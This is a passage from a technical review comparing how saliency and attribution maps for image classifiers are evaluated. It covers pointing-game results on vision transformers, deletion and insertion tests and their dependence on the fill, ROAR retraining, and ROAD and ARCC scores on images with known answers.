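Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the finished maps. Unlike SmoothGrad, which computes a new gradient for every noisy copy of the picture, this takes no extra runs of the network. On VGG19, blurring considerably improved the GridPG scores of integrated gradients and gradient times input. With the widest blur, 257 pixels, integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Scores on DiFull dropped slightly because the blur spreads some weight across the borders between cells.

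The blurred maps also succeeded and failed on the same grids as Grad-CAM. On VGG19, a blur 129 pixels wide raised the rank correlation between the localisation scores of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78.

Blurring works because positive and negative values are mixed in a raw map. In a ReLU network, gradient times input adds up to the class score, apart from constants learned in training. If the network mostly combines nearby pixels, a local average shows that neighbourhood's total contribution. In a picture of a dog and a wolf, the raw map was bright on both animals, but only the dog was positive after blurring.

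However, blurring gradient times input hardly helped on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres activations around zero and so makes their signs nearly arbitrary. They tested this by repeating the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and the improvement disappeared there too. Blurring still improved integrated gradients on ResNet152, but less than on VGG19.

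A blur this wide removes the fine resolution that was the gradient map's main appeal. The test doesn't measure this loss, because each cell is 224 pixels wide and a method only has to pick the right quarter of the picture.

### Does the order hold for vision transformers?

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives pointing-game accuracy for four of the networks. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation.

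| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82% | 65% | 62% | 66% |
| SmoothGrad | 97% | 85% | 79% | 92% |
| Occlusion | 95% | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| RISE | 82% | 73% | 68% | 78% |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 100% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97% | 49% | 100% | 56% |

On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, Grad-CAM beats RISE and RISE beats the gradient, as they did on ResNet-50 in 2019. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM comes last. Across all eight networks, the average rank correlation between the networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the type of attention may not explain all of the differences in ranking.

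The paper attributes Grad-CAM's failure to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every position. Consistent with this, EfficientViT's last feature maps were much flatter than Swin's. But ViT-B/16 also mixes information globally, and Grad-CAM worked well there, so global mixing can't be the whole explanation.

Grad-CAM++ did worse than a random point on ViT-B/16. *Does Explainability Transfer?* traces this to the unstable denominator that Lerma and Lucas had criticised. The denominator does no harm after a ReLU, but it can cause trouble in a transformer because the activations can be negative.

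The scores in the table are high partly because the target was a box around the object, and the average box filled 59 per cent of the picture. A random point scored 61 per cent. *Does Explainability Transfer?* therefore also measured what share of each gradient and CAM map lay inside the object's exact outline, where a random map would score 18 per cent. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 100 to 51 per cent, and no method exceeded 60 per cent on any network. VarGrad, which uses the variance rather than the average of gradients over noisy copies of the picture, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

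The results also depend on the choice of pictures. In *Playing the Network Backward*, LRP with the gamma rule hit the object in 87.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures on ViT-B/16, but in 59.1 per cent of cases on VOC 2012. LIME's score fell much less, from 89.7 to 78.5 per cent, though ties help it in both tests. The network had learned ImageNet's classes, so the testers had to replace each VOC label with the nearest ImageNet class, such as "sorrel" for "horse".

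Neither 2026 comparison includes c-MWP or extremal perturbations, so they don't show whether the methods that did best on ResNet50 and VGG16 would also do best on a transformer. *DAVE* (2026) uses the grid pointing game on vision transformers, but its baselines are gradient methods and methods designed for transformers.

"Grad-CAM" can mean different things on a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of how researchers adapt the method, found that papers often don't report which layer they used or how they turned tokens back into a grid. Some apply gradients directly to attention weights and still call the result Grad-CAM. The choice of layer can also determine whether there is a map at all. ViT-B/16 computes its output from a special class token, so after the last block the image patches no longer affect the score and their gradients are zero. *Does Explainability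 Transfer?* avoids this by using the normalisation step at the start of that block. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* describes using the normalisation step after the block.

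## Comparing faithfulness by removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion test a heat map's faithfulness without needing any marked objects. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests along with RISE. In each test, they remove or restore a picture's pixels in the order the map ranks them and track the class probability as they go.

### Two areas under a curve

To calculate a deletion score, a program sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, runs the network and records the class probability. It repeats this with the next pixels in the ranking until the whole picture is gone. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction removed. If $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_n$ are the probabilities after 0 to $n$ equal steps, the area is

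$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{P_0}{2}+P_1+\dots+P_{n-1}+\frac{P_n}{2}\right).$$

With a good map, the probability drops sharply early in deletion, so a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels, most important first. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a larger area under the insertion curve is better.

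Suppose a picture consists of four equal blocks, and one map ranks them A, B, C, D while another ranks them in reverse.

| Blocks removed | Probability, A removed first | Probability, D removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion area | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The first map is clearly better. The same numbers also give its insertion score if insertion uses the same fill. Restoring A, B, C and D in turn produces the same pictures as removing D, C, B and A, but in the opposite order, so the first map's insertion area is 0.54. With a single fill, insertion minus deletion is therefore the area from removing the least important pixels first minus the area from removing the most important first.

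Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for insertion and deletion, so their scores don't have this relation. They start insertion from a blurred image because sharp-edged regions on a plain background can create false evidence. An oval piece of a picture, for example, might look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

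### The first scores, and the gradient's place among them

The 2018 comparison used ImageNet's validation pictures and two networks.

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

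RISE has the best score in every column, though its lead over LIME on VGG16 deletion is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs of RISE. RISE also used 8,000 passes on ResNet50, one per mask, while the sliding square, which was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, used 441. Some of the gap between RISE and the sliding square may therefore come from the square's size and the number of passes.

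A plain gradient map was not in that comparison. Novello and colleagues included one in 2022, when they tested their HSIC method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They also calculated μFidelity, which hides random sets of pixels, each covering a fifth of the picture, and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of the hidden pixels' scores. Their results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
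|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.158 | 0.357 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 0.162 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.127 | 0.379 | 0.230 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.142 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.182 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.187 |

The gradient map comes last of these six on deletion and insertion. On μFidelity, it is level with RISE and HSIC, given margins of error of about 0.03. Its poor results therefore depend partly on the faithfulness metric.

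RISE's insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.727 in 2018, but Novello and colleagues measured 0.554. They started from a black picture instead of a blurred one, which probably explains most of the difference. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same method and type of network.

### Testing occlusion with more occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues had tested Grad-CAM more directly. They took occlusion maps as the standard of faithfulness and measured how well other maps agreed with them on 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation), 0.254 for plain Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

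The Grad-CAM paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. That claim is too strong, because all five correlations with the occlusion maps are low and occlusion is an imperfect standard. A heat map that correctly highlights duplicate evidence would score lower if the occlusion map missed that evidence.

Deletion has a milder form of the same problem, because it also hides pixels and records the effect. If a deletion test removes blocks with the same size and fill as the patches of an occlusion map, its first step repeats one of the measurements used to make the map, so the map's top block is by definition the best first choice. This isn't guaranteed for later steps, because the effect of removing another block depends on what has already been removed. Sliding occlusion had the worst deletion scores in the 2018 table, so a method's resemblance to the test doesn't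 ensure a good score.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that which methods score best on a linear network depends on how the test changes the pixels. When the test sets removed pixels to zero, occlusion, RISE, gradient times input and integrated gradients all reach the best possible deletion score. When it adds random noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

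For example, a network with two input pixels might compute the score $S = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ matters more, as in an occlusion map. Adding noise between 0 and 1 instead raises the score by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more, as in a gradient map. Each map is correct for one kind of change to the input, and the fill determines which kind the test measures.

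### The fill changes the ranking

Deep networks show the same dependence on the fill. Picard and colleagues ran deletion on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They tried 11 fills, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another, as it did on a vision transformer.

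The ranking under insertion was much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered picture was to the network by comparing the network's internal features for that picture with those for the nearest ordinary picture. Insertion accumulated 80 per cent of its area on highly unfamiliar pictures, whereas deletion accumulated the same share while the picture was still fairly normal. They argue that insertion mostly favours whichever map makes the picture familiar to the network in the fewest steps, and that this depends little on the fill. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Novello and colleagues also prefer deletion, because it starts from the real picture.

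No fill in the experiment both removed the evidence and kept the picture familiar, and inpainting didn't solve the problem. With most fills, the network classified the picture with high confidence even when it contained only fill. Picard and colleagues therefore generate a picture for each network that produces zero activation in the layer before the class scores, and use its pixels as the fill. This improved the balance between the two aims, but every network needs its own fill.

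Another solution, available with a vision transformer, is to stop the network from attending to the removed patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) compared this attention masking with three fills on a classifier of breast MRI scans. The dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 of them for testing, labelled as malignant, benign or without a lesion. Two of the fills, black and white, lay outside the range of brightness in the test scans, and the third was the lowest brightness in each scan. The table gives deletion areas for three of the methods and for a random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers with the gradients for a class.

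| Ranking | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beats a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random by 0.176, and HiResCAM is clearly better than chance. The black patches apparently disrupt the network so much that it hardly matters which patches the test removes. This is a good argument for attention masking and for always including a random ranking, since 0.346 looks like a good score without the random ranking's 0.355 for comparison.

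Poolpol and colleagues also say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because the differences between them are at most 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap widely. Their order also changed with the choice of curve. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 to 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30 per cent of deletion, where lower is better (0.110 to 0.117).

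Poolpol and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM without its class information. When they averaged its maps for all three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 for a random ranking. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on these scans therefore came from computing the map for a specific class, so a direct comparison with plain attention maps, which are the same for every class, would be unfair. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the methods may rank differently on better networks.

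### Sharp maps win deletion and broad maps win insertion

HSIC beat RISE on deletion but lost to it on insertion, and Novello and colleagues suspected that the sharpness of the maps caused this. They tested the idea on 1,000 pictures by changing the grid of their own method, keeping the basic method and the network, MobileNetV2, the same. Going from a 6-by-6 to a 10-by-10 grid improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. Researchers could therefore make the same technique look better or worse against a rival by choosing a grid to suit the test.

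Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map gains nothing from having large values over a wide area. Its scores depend on the shape of the regions that its top pixels form. A sharp map is ideal for deletion because it can remove a small decisive feature at once. For insertion, the network has to recognise something in a mostly blurred or black picture, and a large connected piece of the object helps more than scattered details. The top pixels of a gradient map are speckles that restore very little that looks like an object, which probably explains part of its low insertion score.

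The trade-off also appears in networks for segmentation, which assign a class to every pixel. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, March 2026) tested four methods with three such networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 and SBD, a related set of outlined objects. The methods were used to explain the average class probability inside an object's outline. For deletion, the researchers replaced the top fifth of the pixels inside the outline with the mean colour and measured how much the probability fell, as a share of its original value, so a larger number is better here. For insertion, they restored those pixels to a picture filled with the mean colour.

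The first method was a form of Grad-CAM, and the second multiplied activations by gradients position by position, as HiResCAM does. The third was occlusion on a fixed grid. The fourth, Dual-Evidence Attribution, combined the second and third. On SBD, occlusion lowered the probability by 45 per cent and the position-by-position method by 22 per cent. On VOC, the figures were 52 and 29 per cent. The order of these two methods was reversed on the insertion scores.

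| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for segmentation | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Position-by-position gradients | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Occlusion on a grid | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Dual-Evidence Attribution | 0.114 | 0.074 |

Occlusion had the best deletion score of all four methods and the worst insertion score on both datasets. Sakib and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's success on insertion to its broad maps, and they treat insertion as a complementary check instead of a way to rank methods. Their study therefore gives more weight to deletion, but its results don't establish which method is most faithful. Occlusion hides parts of the picture and measures the fall in the same quantity that the deletion test uses, which gave it an advantage on that test. The insertion scores also varied a lot between runs, and the study reports no formal significance tests.

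Sakib and colleagues ran a second deletion test outside the object, where removing highly ranked pixels should ideally have little effect. For the position-by-position method on the network DeepLabV3, the change was about 2.57 times the original probability. A probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so in those runs covering the surroundings must have greatly raised the class probability inside the outline. Either the surroundings had been lowering that probability or the flat patches distorted the network's output, but the test can't show which.

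In the gigapixel images that Danese and colleagues study, the evidence can occupy less than 0.01 per cent of the area. If each deletion step removes 1 per cent of the pixels, the evidence disappears in the first step whether the map ranked it first or anywhere else in its top 1 per cent. They therefore use steps on a logarithmic scale, starting very small. They also warn that a map can score well on deletion because of the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

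### Retraining the network after removal

If removal confuses a network because it has never seen pictures with holes, one remedy is to train it on such pictures. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), this became a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The procedure is:

1. Make a heat map for every training and test picture.
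2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

The better the map, the more the accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating pixel importance with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two other collections, which required 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

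Removing pixels at random provides a control that shows how much accuracy a network loses because it is unfamiliar with damaged pictures. A network trained on intact pictures had 76.68 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information.

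Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings under ROAR. Averaging over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad didn't help either, but squaring the gradients before averaging them helped a great deal, and so did VarGrad. The study didn't include occlusion, RISE, excitation backpropagation or Grad-CAM.

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests new networks and not the one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative for the original network too. They support the method with artificial data in which each example has 16 features:

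$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label, while the noise $\eta$ affects all 16. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

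The example can also be read differently. The 12 other features contain information about the noise $\eta$ but not about the label, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the four informative features. Removing them disrupts the subtraction, so on this reading the quick fall in accuracy correctly showed that the trained model had been using them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features, so its accuracy stays high. ROAR is thus better at measuring which pixels contain information about the class, while deletion is closer to measuring which pixels a particular network depends on, apart from the confusion that the fill causes.

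Retraining doesn't remove the influence of a map's sharpness either. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With rankings from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy stayed high until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did much better. They also did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so a network can learn to reconstruct scattered missing pixels but not a whole missing region. But if the missing region is shaped like a dog, a retrained network may recognise the dog from that shape, which would lower an accurate map's score.

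### Pictures with a known answer

Researchers can also check the faithfulness tests themselves by using pictures for which they know the correct map. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so a network could not use the background to tell them apart, and the correct map was the shape itself. Four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny) reached about 99 per cent accuracy.

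Domeniconi and colleagues made maps with ten methods, including Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, integrated gradients and LIME. They measured how closely each map matched the shape, and then how well each faithfulness metric predicted that match. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with individually removable parts. Average drop, a test from the Grad-CAM++ paper, had the lowest correlation with the true quality in both comparisons.

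A relative of deletion called remove and debias, or ROAD, did much better. It needs no retraining, and it fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. If $L_k$ is the class probability after removing the least important fraction $k$ of the pixels, and $M_k$ the probability after removing the most important fraction, the score in this study is

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}(L_k-M_k),\qquad k\in\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}.$$

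This score is insertion minus deletion with a single fill, measured at four points. Like insertion and deletion, it depends only on the order of the values in a map. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map, which makes the map look far more spread out, the map's ROAD score stayed at 0.71.

They therefore combined ROAD with two other measures in a metric called ARCC. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is low for a small bright area. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map of the same picture after masking it with the first one. ARCC is the harmonic mean:

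$$\text{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

ARCC is a harmonic mean, so a single bad component lowers it sharply. With a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.1 and a ROAD score of 0.5, ARCC is 0.71. If only the ROAD score falls, to 0.05, ARCC drops to 0.14. An older metric, ADCC, has the same form but uses average drop in place of ROAD. ADCC is misleadingly high for a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere, because the map only dims the picture and the network can still recognise the object. ROAD and ARCC were both low for this map, for random maps and for maps made almost entirely of ones.

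ARCC had the highest correlation with the truth on the geometric shapes, but on FunnyBirds it did about as well as ROAD. Some of its success on the shapes may be due to their size, since many were very small and ARCC gives higher scores to heat maps with small bright areas. That preference would be wrong for a network that uses most of the picture. So the study supports ROAD over average drop quite firmly, but ARCC over ROAD only for small objects. It didn't test the original deletion and insertion scores.

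A similar caution applies to RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose in the same paper and judge mainly by ARCC. It multiplies maps from several layers together, which shrinks the bright area. On ResNet18, RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51, but a smaller bright area automatically improves one of ARCC's three components.

The known answer also has limits. The background cannot help to identify the shape, so marking it is an error, much like marking a part of the picture that the network's design disconnects. But a network might tell a triangle from a square by one corner, and a map that marked only that corner would be correct but match the whole shape poorly.

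### When a method optimises the test itself

All these tests are less informative about methods built to pass them, such as Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues found that Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on the network ConvNeXt was 0.20 when removed pixels were set to zero but only 0.06 when they were blurred. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains a network to rank pixels and reports deletion scores, insertion scores and the difference between them.

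In such cases, a high score still shows that the chosen pixels control this network's output under this fill, which anyone can confirm by running the network. That may be enough for someone who wants the smallest region that keeps the answer intact. But the score is no longer independent evidence that the map describes how the network handled the complete picture, because the training could have exploited the network's odd reactions to damaged pictures.

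A two-input network shows how features that the network didn't originally use can earn a high insertion score, as Zhang and McMillan found. Let

$$f = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad a=1,\quad b=0.9.$$

With both inputs present, the ReLU is off and the whole output of 1 comes from $a$. If only $b$ is visible, the ReLU switches on and the output is 0.9. A map that ranks $b$ first therefore gets an insertion area of 0.70, almost as high as the 0.75 for a map that ranks $a$ first, even though $b$ contributed nothing to the original output. The test correctly shows that $b$ is nearly sufficient on its own, but it can't show that the original output came from $a$.

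Using a fill and a metric that played no part in the training is a partial safeguard. Detecting a change of route like the one in the example also requires comparing the network's internal activations for the masked and complete pictures, which is impossible with a service that returns only scores.
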